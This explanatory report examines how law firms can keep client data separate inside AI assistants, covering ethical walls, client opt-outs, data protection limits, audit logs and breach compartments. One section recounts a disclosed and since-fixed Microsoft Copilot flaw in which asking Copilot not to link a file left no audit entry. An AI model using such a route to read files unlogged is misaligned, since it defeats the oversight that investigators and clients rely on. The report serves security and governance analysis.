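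Search causes a problem that the paper didn't have to consider. Ana, newly hired, asks a general question about loan terms. If Northbank and Southbank each supply 5 percent of the relevant passages, the chance that an answer built from ten passages includes both banks is

$$1 - 2 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.9^{10} \approx 15\%$$

The software could keep the first bank in the list and drop the other, but then a tiny difference in similarity scores would determine which bank Ana may work for from now on. She might not notice, because the model could have received a Northbank passage without using it in the answer. Firms are better off assigning people to sides in advance, as their conflicts staff already do. That gives up the free choice that Brewer and Nash considered essential to the policy.

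The writing rule, on the other hand, suits software better than people. Ana can't forget Northbank when she starts drafting for Tarn, but the assistant can begin a request with only Tarn's papers and general material, so its draft can safely go into Tarn's file.

This works only if nothing carries over between requests. A memory feature might store a preferred loan clause from Northbank and suggest it in Southbank's contract. A cache of recent answers might give Ben a reply written for Ana. Training a model on both banks' files mixes their information in a way that no later check can undo.

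Walls put up late are awkward for the same reason. Suppose Tarn decides in June to bid for another of the firm's clients, and the firm puts up a wall that day. Ana may have asked the assistant about both companies in May. Closing the documents to her doesn't remove the passages quoted in her old chats, so the wall has to cover those chats too.

### Three ways to separate clients, and how each one fails

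Suppose the example firm's 1.2 million documents belong to 2,000 clients, each with 600 documents, or about 6,000 chunks. The firm could give each client a separate system, give each client a separate index inside one shared system, or put everything in one index and tag each chunk with the client's name. The table uses an invented running cost of £200 a month for each separate system.

| | Separate systems | Separate indexes in one system | One index with client tags |
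|---|---|---|---|
| Single error that breaks it | Someone gets a login to the wrong system or uploads a file to it | The software opens the wrong client's index | A search runs without the filter, or a document has the wrong tag |
| What that error opens | One client's documents, or one file | One client's 6,000 chunks | All 12 million chunks, or one document |
| What a stolen administrator's login opens | One client, if each system has its own administrator | All clients | All clients |
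| Main cost | £4.8 million a year for 2,000 systems | Several searches for staff with several clients | Slower filtered searches |

The two shared designs fail in different ways. If the software opens the wrong index, Ana gets passages from another client, most likely one with nothing to do with warehouses, and she will probably see that something is wrong. If the filter is missing, she gets the most relevant passages in the whole firm. For a question about a food company's warehouse lease, those may well come from the lease of Tarn's closest competitor, and the answer will look sensible.

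The missing filter can also affect many people before anyone notices. If the firm's 1,000 employees each send 20 prompts a month, a faulty software release that lasts a week would leave about 4,600 prompts unfiltered. The firm can make this much less likely by having the database reject any search that doesn't name a client, so that forgetting the filter causes an error instead of a leak.

Unlike splitting an index by role, splitting it by client duplicates almost nothing, because each client document belongs to only one client. An exact search of one client's 6,000 chunks takes about 4.6 million multiplications, compared with 9.2 billion for the whole index, and needs no graph. A lawyer with eight clients can search eight small indexes with far less computation than one full search. However, the administrator has to keep 2,000 indexes up to date.

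Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* (2026) lists leakage between tenants among the main threats to an index and recommends isolating each tenant's embeddings. It also advises having a separate system decide who may see what, while the index only applies the decision, and calls combining the two roles a common design failure. Okta sells systems that make such decisions, but its advice fits the arithmetic above, because one mistake in the search software would otherwise remove both the decision and its enforcement.

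Full separation makes sense for a few clients. A firm that gave each of its ten most sensitive clients a separate system would pay £24,000 a year at the same rate, and only those clients would be protected against a break-in at the shared assistant.

### What law firms and their suppliers have done

Many large law firms use Harvey, an AI product for legal work. When lawyers export files and upload them to Harvey by hand, they pick the files for each task, usually from one matter, which helps keep clients' data apart. Connecting Harvey directly to a firm's documents removes this step. In Ropes & Gray's *Winston Burt Discusses AI Technology Integration and Streamlining Legal Workflows* (2025), the American firm's director of legal technology says that linking Harvey to the firm's main document store ended the "time-consuming export-and-upload process" and sped up adoption.

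Lawyers can also use the link to run Harvey on documents in the store and save work back there. Brewer and Nash's second rule controls such saving, because a draft based on two clients' papers could end up in either client's file.

The British firm Burges Salmon gave the whole firm Microsoft Copilot and, after a trial, adopted Harvey for work on particular matters. Using two assistants could make it easier to keep clients' data apart if staff keep client papers out of Copilot, but a firm can't rely on that once Copilot searches the same files.

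Intapp acknowledged in February 2026 that ethical walls had historically not extended into AI platforms. Compliance had depended on users policing themselves and on improvised audit logs. Intapp's main example is a lawyer barred from a lawsuit because the firm represents the other side. The document store blocks that lawyer from opening the files, but the AI tool has no such block until a wall covers it too.

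Harvey (2026) announced in July that its product now enforces walls set in Intapp's software. According to Blockchain.News, Harvey confines each agent task to one client matter with a security boundary, not just a document tag, and blocks walled documents during retrieval. Intapp made the link available to all customers after a trial with selected firms. Intapp says one set of policies now covers Harvey, Microsoft Copilot and its own assistant, Celeste, and that the software records which policy applied.

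Confining each task to a matter is the right approach in principle, because the check happens before the model reads anything and it is obvious where to file each draft. The evidence that it works comes from the two companies selling it. Intapp argues for its product partly by reporting that 5 percent of law firm leaders trust their AI quality controls, but that figure concerns quality in general and doesn't measure how often walls fail. A wall in Harvey also can't make up for a conflict that nobody recorded in Intapp, so all three assistants will ignore it.

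### What professional rules and clients require

The American Bar Association is a voluntary body whose model rules most US states follow. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from what users enter, and that a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough. It also says that a tool used only inside one firm can reveal a client's information to colleagues behind an ethical wall.

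State bodies have since applied the same duties to newer tools. Alabama's opinion creates no new obligations and only shows how existing ones apply, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover confidentiality, conflicts of interest and AI systems authorised to act under separate headings.

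The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that an agent with standing access to a firm's email, documents and client files may disclose confidential information across matters. Under the guidance, lawyers must limit what the agent can reach and monitor it more closely the more independence and access it has. They can't rely on a supplier's general marketing assurances.

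The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would count exposing information to an AI tool as "revealing" it if doing so creates a substantial risk of use inconsistent with the lawyer's duty. Lawyers would have to consider whether the tool keeps the data or trains on it, how secure it is, and whether unauthorised people could get access. Under this test, a lawyer could breach the duty before anyone had read the information. The second round of public comment closed on 6 August.

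California's Senate Bill 574 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026), it prohibits lawyers from entering confidential or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system. Read literally, that would rule out an internal assistant for nearly all client work. The law firm Holland & Knight reads it more narrowly, as possibly ruling out some consumer tools. This reading seems more likely, because the law expressly lets lawyers use AI to assist them, and it would be hard to review a client's documents with AI without entering anything nonpublic.

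Florida's state bar is considering an opinion on AI agents that would have lawyers tell clients when an agent is recording their conversations (Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*). A committee is due to vote on it in December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

Clients add their own terms. Large companies often send their lawyers "outside counsel guidelines", which cover billing, staffing and, increasingly, AI. California's guidance says a lawyer must follow any client instructions that restrict the use of AI. Some clients, however, want their lawyers to use it. An innovation director at a large law firm told Asplund, in *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, that clients ask for Harvey by name. A client can want its lawyers to use AI but forbid them to use its documents for anyone else, and the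 firm then needs a system that can meet both demands.

### Five things a client can mean by opting out

If Tarn's lawyers write "our data must not be used in your AI", the firm has to find out what they mean, because the phrase can cover at least five different requests, and each requires different changes.

| What the client means | Chunks and embeddings | Caches and chat logs | Backups | Trained models |
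|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Keep | Keep, but leave out of training data | Keep | Retire or retrain any that used the documents |
| No retrieval | Delete, and stop the connector from copying them again | Clear cached answers and deal with old chats that quote the documents | Wait for old copies to expire | Stop using any that learned from the documents to answer questions |
| No use for other clients | Keep behind a wall | Keep behind the same wall | Keep, with the wall restored too | Limit to people who may open all the documents used |
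| No retention | Fetch text live and discard it after each answer | Delete after each answer | Make none of this material | Train none |
| No AI at all | Delete | Delete | Wait for old copies to expire | Retire or retrain |

#### No training

This is the easiest promise to keep if the firm has never trained a model on client documents and its contract forbids its supplier to do so. If the promise is broken, it is also the hardest to repair, because the firm can't pick out Tarn's 600 documents from a trained model and delete them. Researchers have methods for removing the effect of particular material from a model, but the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without it.

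If 20 of the 2,000 clients withdrew each year, a firm with one shared model would have to retrain it 20 times. If it retrained only every three months, it could go on using a client's material for up to three months after the client objected. A firm could avoid this by training a small add-on for each client and leaving the shared model unchanged. When Tarn withdrew, the firm would delete Tarn's add-on.

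Tarn has little chance of checking. It could plant an invented phrase in a document and ask the model about it later. If the model repeated the phrase, that would be good evidence of training or retrieval. If it didn't, Tarn would learn almost nothing, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data.

#### No retrieval

The firm has to delete Tarn's chunks and embeddings and also stop the connector from fetching Tarn's folder, or the next synchronisation will restore them. Many graph indexes at first only mark an entry as deleted, because searches still pass through it. The embedding, which can reveal roughly what the passage said, stays on disk until the software rebuilds that part of the graph.

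One client's data is harder to find in chat logs. If 1,000 employees each write 20 prompts a month, the firm accumulates 240,000 prompts a year, and an average client accounts for about 120 of them. A search for "Tarn Foods" will find only those that use the name. If a third say only "the client" or "the warehouse lease", the search will miss 40 of the 120. A firm that makes staff choose a matter before each chat can delete all 120 at once.

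If the firm keeps its backups for 90 days, Tarn's chunks stay in the backups until day 90, even though the assistant stopped finding them on day one. Restoring a backup from before the deletion also restores the chunks, so the firm needs a list of past deletions to reapply.

Other clients' files may mention Tarn as well. A competitor's file might contain an analysis of Tarn's prices based on public information, and the firm can't delete that on Tarn's behalf. Tarn can at least check whether the firm has met part of this request by watching someone at the firm search for Tarn's name and for distinctive phrases from its lease.

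#### No use for other clients

In this case the firm deletes nothing and keeps Tarn's documents behind a wall that covers the index, the caches and the chats. Work derived from those documents is harder to separate. If a lawyer turned Tarn's notice clause into a template two years ago and removed the names, dozens of other clients may already have used it. Tarn may not mind, but the firm should agree with the client on whether such templates count as Tarn's data.

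Tarn can't check this request by testing, because the leak would appear in answers written for other clients, which Tarn has no right to see. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing company AI, suggests logging who made each search, which sources the software considered, and why it allowed or refused them. An independent auditor could use that log to check whether a passage from Tarn's documents ever went into an answer for another client. The auditor would need access to everyone's records, and the result would be only as reliable as the log.

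#### No retention, and no AI

Clients who ask for no retention usually mean that the supplier shouldn't keep their data, since professional rules often require the firm to keep its files for years. The assistant can fetch Tarn's lease when a question needs it, use it for that answer and then discard it. Tarn has to trust every company in the supply chain to discard it too, as Notion trusted Fireworks.

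A ban on all AI is probably the least practical option. California's guidance notes that many products lawyers already use, including research platforms and document review systems, contain AI but are not always described that way. Search, transcription and spam filtering may also use it. The firm can exclude Tarn's folder from the assistant, but it would have to replace or reconfigure much of its ordinary software to honour the request fully. Even then, staff could paste a paragraph into an AI tool of their own.

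The client can also undermine its own request by using outside AI tools. The Florida proposal would have lawyers warn clients that prompts, files and chat histories they create with an outside provider may lose attorney-client privilege, which normally keeps legal advice secret in court. Deleting every copy at the firm won't help if Tarn's property manager pastes the firm's advice into a public chatbot.

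A client can test today whether an assistant finds its documents, and can have an auditor check whether they are used for other clients, but it has to take most promises about training and retention on trust. A precise contract still helps, because Tarn can hold the firm to "no retrieval and no training, with deletion from backups within 90 days" but not to "no AI".

### When data collected for one job is used for another

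Data protection law sets further limits, whatever the client asked for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. It covers information about people, so it protects the names and salaries of Tarn's staff but not the rent on Tarn's warehouse.

Suppose Tarn gives the firm a list of 300 employees so it can advise on redundancies. The assistant indexes the list, and a lawyer working for another client later asks what redundancy terms food companies usually offer. Answering that question from the list would use the data for a new purpose. Unless the employees have consented or a law allows it, the firm has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the circumstances in which it received the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible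 consequences for the employees, and safeguards such as encryption. The firm might be allowed to give an average over many companies, but probably not an answer that let a reader pick out one person's payment.

Permission checks don't help much, because they verify who the reader is but not what the reader is doing. A lawyer who works for both companies may be allowed to open the list but not to use it for the second company. Sure recommends limiting retrieval by the business purpose of the request as well as the person's role and the client's contract. Confining each chat to one matter is a rough but workable way to do this, since the matter usually implies the purpose.

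The law also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles it on a controller's instructions. A law firm giving advice is usually a controller, while a firm that only runs Tarn's payroll is a processor. The payroll firm may not use the data for its own purposes, and must delete or return it when the service ends. If it adds the data to an assistant that serves other clients, it is deciding the purpose itself, so the law treats it as a controller for that use, which has no obvious legal basis.

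The main regulatory statement on trained models is Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Authorities must judge each case, partly by how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority can order corrective measures, up to deleting the model. The risk of losing a model trained on 2,000 clients' files is another reason for the example firm not to train one.

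### What the firm loses by separating clients

Strict separation undermines one of the main reasons for buying an assistant. When Ana drafts a lease for Tarn, she wants to know how the firm has handled similar leases, and the answers are in other clients' files. If every matter is closed, she can search only Tarn's 600 documents and any general material the firm provides, instead of 80,000 documents. Intapp's software lets a firm lock only the most sensitive documents in a matter and leave the rest open for sharing knowledge.

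A firm can leave files open by default and add walls where it knows of a conflict, or close files by default and open them as needed. With 2,000 clients there are almost two million pairs of clients, and only a few hundred may compete, so the first approach lets the firm reuse far more of its work. But the firm has to know about each conflict. Perhaps only two partners know that Tarn plans to buy another client, and they can't explain to the rest of the firm why a wall is suddenly necessary. As with ordinary permissions, staff will report a file that is wrongly closed to them but not a missing wall.

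Brewer and Nash's solution is to sanitise the material, so the firm could build a library of past work with the clients' identities removed. If a lawyer took half an hour to clean each of 10,000 documents, the library would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. A language model could do the first pass much more cheaply, but a name is easier to remove than a distinctive set of facts. Everyone in the trade may know which client is meant by "a food company closing its only warehouse in Leeds".

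Averages can also reveal a client's data. Suppose the assistant reports an average warehouse rent of £8.20 per square foot for the firm's clients in one town. If there are only two and Tarn's own rent is £7.60, Tarn can work out that the other pays 2 × 8.20 − 7.60 = £8.80. With 40 clients, Tarn learns only the average of the other 39. Even then, if the figure rises to £8.25 when one more client joins, Tarn can work out that the newcomer pays 41 × 8.25 − 40 × 8.20 = £10.25. Brewer and Nash note that sanitising works only when there is enough data to stop readers from working out where it came from. The firm should therefore refuse to give averages over small groups and update the others rarely.

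For a firm like the example, closing client files by default and maintaining a reviewed library is probably the better choice. Lawyers mostly want a good clause or checklist from old matters, and these remain quite useful with the names removed. Consultancies may lose more, because much of their value comes from comparing companies in the same industry, and those comparisons are often most useful in industries with few companies.

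Opt-outs weaken the library too. A client that withholds its documents can still benefit from clauses the firm developed for others, so it loses almost nothing by refusing. If only Tarn refuses, the library will be barely affected. But the clients with the strongest bargaining position tend to have the most unusual deals, and if they all refuse, the library will consist mostly of routine work that a general-purpose model could have drafted without it.

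## Does a central assistant make oversight easier or harder?

Suppose a newspaper reports that Tarn Foods is preparing to sell itself, and the example firm needs to find out which of its staff knew. Before the firm had an assistant, an investigator could go through the 12 stores and list everyone who had opened the relevant files. Now the investigator can also read what people asked the assistant, but some staff may have learned about the sale without opening any of the files.

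### One log, one set of rules, one switch

Each of the 12 stores keeps its own log in its own format, while the assistant's log covers all 12 and can include the questions people ask. If Ben opened 40 files in October, he might have been working hard or stealing, but if the log shows he asked which clients were planning to sell a business, somebody should probably talk to him. A thief using Ana's password finds documents faster through the assistant, but has to type in what they are looking for, which the log can record.

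Sure argues for central control because departments that build separate AI tools must each set up their own access rules and audit records, and the firm may not know which tools exist. Sure offers this as a reference model and hasn't tested it in a company.

A single off switch has limited use, because Ben can still log in to the stores after the firm cuts him off from the assistant. A rule applied in one place can also fail for everyone at once, as Microsoft's did in February when Copilot summarised confidential emails. A firm that builds an assistant on another company's model may depend on that company's controls too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of suppliers' documentation, found that only two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered a way to suspend or revoke a running deployment.

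### When staff use outside tools instead

Staff at a firm that buys no assistant will still use AI. Zscaler, which sells software that inspects companies' internet traffic, measured 18,033 terabytes going to AI and machine-learning tools in 2025, 93 percent more than a year earlier. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports that Grammarly and ChatGPT together accounted for 59 percent of the transfers. Zscaler also counted more than 410 million violations of data loss prevention rules involving ChatGPT, up 99 percent. These are automatic matches, so some will be false alarms. Violations and traffic grew at about the same rate, so the rise in violations probably came from heavier use rather than greater carelessness.

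Approving an AI tool doesn't stop it from exposing data. BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving companies, surveyed security leaders, and 47 percent said an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) reports that 77 percent of those incidents involved a tool the company had approved. Staff may use approved tools far more than others, so this doesn't show that approved tools are riskier. Almost all the organisations had a policy on AI use, but 35 percent had a written ban on entering certain information and no technical means of enforcing it. Only 48 percent could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools.

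Neither company measured whether an internal assistant reduces outside use, though it probably does, since staff mostly want help with their work. But that reduction can't by itself justify a full central copy. Suppose 300 of the firm's 1,000 employees each paste one client document a week into an outside tool, or 13,800 documents over a 46-week working year. If the outside tools have the same 2 percent yearly chance of a break-in as the firm's stores, the average loss is 276 documents. The central copy adds 23,520. Even if the assistant ended all the pasting, the pasted documents would have to be 85 times as sensitive as the average one to offset that added loss. The stronger argument for the assistant is that it gives the firm a record of use it would otherwise lack.

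### A list of opened files is no longer enough

When people read documents themselves, a list of the files they opened is a fair guide to what they know. An assistant's logs are a less reliable guide. Suppose the assistant gives the model passages from eight documents, and the answer Ben reads relies on two. A log of all eight will include six files whose contents he never saw, while a log of only the sources cited in the answer may omit a document that influenced it.

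The answer may also contain information that is not in any file. If a model infers from Tarn's travel, calendar and billing records that the company may be for sale and tells Ben, the log will list only those records. An investigator would need the text of the answer to know what Ben had learned.

Firms may also look in the wrong log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that when Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual event for opening a file. The record is accurate, but an investigator who searches only for opened files will miss it. Google (2024), by contrast, introduced a separate entry in Google Drive's own log for each file that its assistant, Gemini, reads to answer a question, and Google (2025) announced a similar entry for emails.

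#### Whose name is on the entry?

The stores' own logs also become less informative. If a connector copies everything into a central index, the store's log records a service account reading 100,000 documents, but not Ana's question. If the assistant queries the store live with Ana's permissions, the log may show her reading files she has never heard of, perhaps at three in the morning when her agent runs a scheduled task. Her employer could then accuse her of opening files that the software opened.

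The remedy is to record the person and the agent separately. Microsoft's record has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. Glean, which sells workplace search and an assistant, marks whether a user or an agent started a search (Glean's *Event schemas*). *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes linking every action to the session, the agent's plan and the credential used, so an investigator can find everything an agent did with one credential after the agent's plan changed.

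Audit records still cover agents only partially. According to *Audit trail*, from the software company H2O.ai, the company's product doesn't audit scheduled tasks, although it does record when a user presses the button to run one. Anthropic has extended its compliance records to sessions with two of its agents, Cowork and Claude Code, including prompts, responses and tool calls, which closes a gap it acknowledges in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The extension is in beta and leaves out sessions that run through other companies' clouds. In BlackFog's survey, 56 percent of security leaders said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls.

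### What a usable log contains

Sure lists the minimum evidence for each retrieval: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision, the sources and their versions, and a reason for allowing, refusing or redacting. For Ana's question about the lease, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "How much notice must Tarn Foods give?" | What she wanted to know |
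| Identity | Ana, asking in person | Whether a person or an agent asked |
| Decision | Three documents allowed, two removed | Whether the permission filter ran |
| Sources | Lease, version 4, chunk 31, and two others | Which text the model received |
| Reason | Member of "Property team", according to the 09:00 copy | Which other answers relied on the same membership |

The document version matters because if somebody amends the lease in April, an auditor who reads the new text will wrongly conclude that Ana's answer in March was a mistake. The reason for access matters when a permission turns out to be wrong. If the firm discovers that an outsider has been in "Property team" since January, it can find every answer that relied on that membership.

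*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would add the similarity scores, the prompt template, the model's settings and the version of the embedding model. After the firm changes its embedding model, old scores can't be compared with new ones, and rerunning the March search can't be expected to give the same results. Even with the same passages, a language model may word its answer differently, so the firm has to store the answer if it wants to know exactly what Ana read.

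Most access control software keeps less than this. *Brain API* (2026) posed six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision and tested whether the record alone was enough to answer them. An ordinary log of allowed and refused requests was enough for two. It didn't show what alternatives the system had considered, which one it had chosen, or whether anyone could reproduce the decision. A fuller record was enough for all six, though both that record and the test came from the same paper.

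### What the main products record

Microsoft automatically records who used Copilot, when, in which application, and which files, emails or other items it accessed. For each item, the log entry can include the sensitivity label, whether a policy blocked access, and whether the software detected a prompt injection in it. The common fields that Microsoft lists don't include the document's version or the reason Ana was allowed to open it. They include ID numbers for the prompt and response, but Microsoft keeps the text in separate compliance records.

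An administrator may see that Ben used Copilot and which files it read, but not what he asked. This happens when the text never reached Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, or when the administrator lacks permission to read it (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*).

Other suppliers divide the information differently. The fields in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* cover the user, action and application, so an investigator has to match them with the Drive and Gmail logs. Gemini Enterprise, which Google sells separately, logs document names once an administrator turns logging on, but replaces questions and answers with a placeholder unless another setting is on (Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging*). Anthropic's audit log for Claude's enterprise customers lists chats and uploads by identifier.

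| Product | Text of questions and answers | Documents the assistant read |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | In separate records | Listed, without versions |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Not among the listed fields | In the logs for Drive and Gmail |
| Gemini Enterprise | Only if an administrator turns it on | Listed by name |
| Glean | Yes, unless the firm has personal data removed | Search results and citations |
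| Claude Enterprise audit log | In separate exports | Uploads listed, but no event for retrieved documents |

Audit logging has improved quickly. In 2026, Google added audit logs to Gemini Notebook that let administrators review what data people accessed there (Google, 2026). Glean keeps the fullest record in the table. It also logs whether the user clicked on a cited source, which helps to separate what someone opened from what only the assistant used. None of the documentation describes recording why the person asking had permission to see a document, which is the hardest of Sure's fields to reconstruct later.

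### The Copilot entries that were missing

An audit log with all the right fields can still lack entries. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had read it. He then found that users could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. An employee planning to join a competitor could have read documents this way without leaving the usual log entry.

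Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that it would complete a fix by the 17th. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but didn't issue a CVE, the public reference number that lets organisations track a security flaw. It told Korman that customers had nothing to install and that only "critical" flaws in such services qualified for a CVE. It also said it didn't plan to notify customers. Korman accepts that withholding the number followed Microsoft's policy, but objects that companies covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may rely on the log to show who saw patients' records.

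The flaw was older than his report. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury had shown it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot for a summary without a link, and the log now listed the files.

The repair couldn't restore the missing entries, and nobody has published how many there were. Korman came across the problem by accident, so it probably affected people who weren't trying to hide anything. If 5 percent of Copilot's reads left no entry and Ben had asked about 40 files, there would be only a 13 percent chance (0.95⁴⁰) that the log recorded all of them. A firm investigating events before 18 August 2025 therefore can't treat the lack of a log entry as proof that someone didn't see a file.

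Microsoft had another logging gap soon afterwards. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, didn't log some administrative changes from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including changes to an agent's sharing, sign-in and logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 Datadog still found that two of the four kinds of event were sometimes missing. Datadog sells monitoring software, but its claim is specific enough for customers to check.

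Firms can check their own logs with little effort. Bertram suggests sending a harmless test prompt and looking for it in the log. A firm could do this every week with several phrasings and a file that nobody else uses.

A different safeguard protects entries after the software writes them. Surapani and colleagues describe logs in which each record contains a code calculated from the record before it. If $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, then

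$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

When each log entry's code depends on the code before it, an intruder who alters entry 500 changes every later code, and anyone who has kept a recent code elsewhere can detect the tampering. *Beyond Training* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered ways to log retrieved sources and citations, but none that would reveal tampering. OpenAI describes the compliance log files that ChatGPT's business customers can export as immutable. Neither linked codes nor immutable files would have helped with the Copilot flaw, because the log entry was never created.

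### What the log costs

A complete log records what employees are working on and worrying about. Google (2025) suggests using its Gemini logs to find heavy users who could teach their colleagues. A manager could use the same logs to find light users. A log with the text of questions would also reveal who had asked about parental leave or how to report a superior. Staff who know this may take such questions to an outside tool, which would undo some of the benefit of having the assistant.

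Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting prompt text in a general audit log would be a major privacy violation, and that an intruder who took over an administrator's account could harvest company secrets from the log. Splunk sells log-analysis software, so it has little reason to argue for logging less. Such an intruder might find material like the chats in McKinsey's Lilli database.

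Courts can demand logs too. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against Microsoft, the company turned over 8.2 million Copilot conversations. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that Microsoft found that 59,545 of them, or 0.7 percent, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. Microsoft cites the low number in its defence, so logs can also help the company that kept them.

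For an ordinary firm, the bigger worry may be the list of files the assistant has read. The law firm Redgrave, cited by Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, warns that if records show Copilot accessed certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant. Suppose Tarn's landlord sues and obtains a year of the example firm's prompts about Tarn. If there are 120 prompts and the assistant read eight documents for each, the log could list as many as 960 documents, more than the 600 in Tarn's own file, and some would belong to other clients. At three minutes each, a lawyer would need 48 hours to decide which were relevant or confidential. A firm that expects a lawsuit also generally has to stop deleting relevant records, so a 90-day limit on keeping chats may not apply to them.

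Logging less text can reduce these drawbacks. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes of inputs and outputs, short codes like those above, instead of the content. An investigator who already has a leaked paragraph can check whether the assistant produced it, but can't browse the log. Hashes of short questions are weaker, because a thief could compute the hash of "Is Tarn Foods for sale?" and look for a match. Using a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the thief doesn't also have the key.

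The firm could also keep two logs. One would hold names, times, documents and decisions for years. The other would hold the text for perhaps 90 days, and reading it would require two people's approval. Some products make this hard. Glean, for example, exports its log as a single stream that customers can't filter by user or content until it arrives, so the receiving system gets everything. Google Cloud, however, lets customers hide individual fields.

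The people who read the logs also need oversight. *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* (Redmond, 2026) describes two new events that record who opens Microsoft's compliance tools.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

For example, Ben found the redundancy plan through the assistant after a personnel officer saved it in the wrong folder and the IT department connected that folder to the assistant. The supplier's software correctly followed the permissions. The officer, the IT department and the supplier can each blame one of the others. The officer can say that Ben would probably never have found the plan without the assistant, and the IT department can say that it didn't know what was in the folder.

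Sure's list of likely owners shows that firms divide this work among many teams. The identity, data governance and AI platform teams control what an assistant retrieves, while risk, legal, compliance and platform engineering enforce policies. Sure recommends that within 30 days a firm list its AI systems and name a business owner and a technical owner for each, which would at least tell staff whom to contact.

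It would be sensible to divide responsibility for oversight by what each party can check. The document's owner can check who should read it. IT can review permissions and test the assistant before switching it on. Only the supplier can see that its filter or log has failed across many customers, so the firm depends on the supplier to tell it. Microsoft did not disclose the missing Copilot log entries, which is a reason to require such notice in the contract, though a small firm has little power to change Microsoft's terms.

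#### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for systems it classes as high-risk, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. An assistant that finds lease clauses isn't normally high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants is. Anthropic's audit log export covers the past 180 days, slightly less than six months, so a firm using Anthropic's assistant for a high-risk purpose would have to export more than once.

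*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the AI Act, the purpose limits in India's data protection law and court orders to disclose evidence all assume there is a record of what the assistant retrieved. The argument is persuasive, but a law that assumes a record gives a firm less guidance than one that lists what the record must contain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified the integrity of audit trails as a gap and, according to Surapani and colleagues, calls for logs that agents can't alter.

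Clients' demands are often more specific than regulators'. Tarn's contract is with the firm, so if Tarn asks who saw its plans, the firm has to answer, even if the log entry is missing because of Microsoft's mistake.

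## Which designs limit the damage from a breach, and what do they cost?

Logs help a firm find out what an intruder took, but they don't reduce the amount taken. The example firm's central copy has a 2 percent yearly chance of a break-in that would expose all 1.2 million documents, for an average loss of 24,000 documents a year. An assistant also brings together access tokens, chat logs and control over answers, and a design that protects the documents may not protect these.

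### Four compartments instead of one index

Suppose the firm divides the copy into four indexes of 300,000 documents each, for property, company law, disputes and its own administration. If each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of a break-in, the average yearly loss is

$$4 \times 0.02 \times 300{,}000 = 24{,}000$$

which is the same as before. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 2 to 7.8 percent. But a single break-in now exposes at most 300,000 documents, and the chance of losing all four indexes in one year is about 1 in 6 million. If harm depends on the pairs of documents a thief can compare, compartments also reduce the average. Each has 45 billion pairs, and the whole copy has 720 billion, so the expected loss falls from 14.4 billion pairs a year to 3.6 billion.

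In practice, compartments are rarely independent. Suppose the theft of one administrator's password would open all four indexes, and this has a yearly chance $q$. Each index also has a separate chance $r$ of a break-in. Then

$$P(\text{all four lost}) = q + (1-q)\,r^4$$

If $q$ and $r$ are both 1 percent, each index still has a risk of about 2 percent, so the average loss hardly changes. The chance of losing everything is 1 percent, half of what it was with one index but far higher than 1 in 6 million.

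A shared key has the same effect as a shared administrator. Login systems sign each token with a secret key, and receiving systems check the signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for every compartment that trusts it. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft guide for US federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, recommends limiting how widely systems trust each signing key and having every token specify which system may accept it and what it allows.

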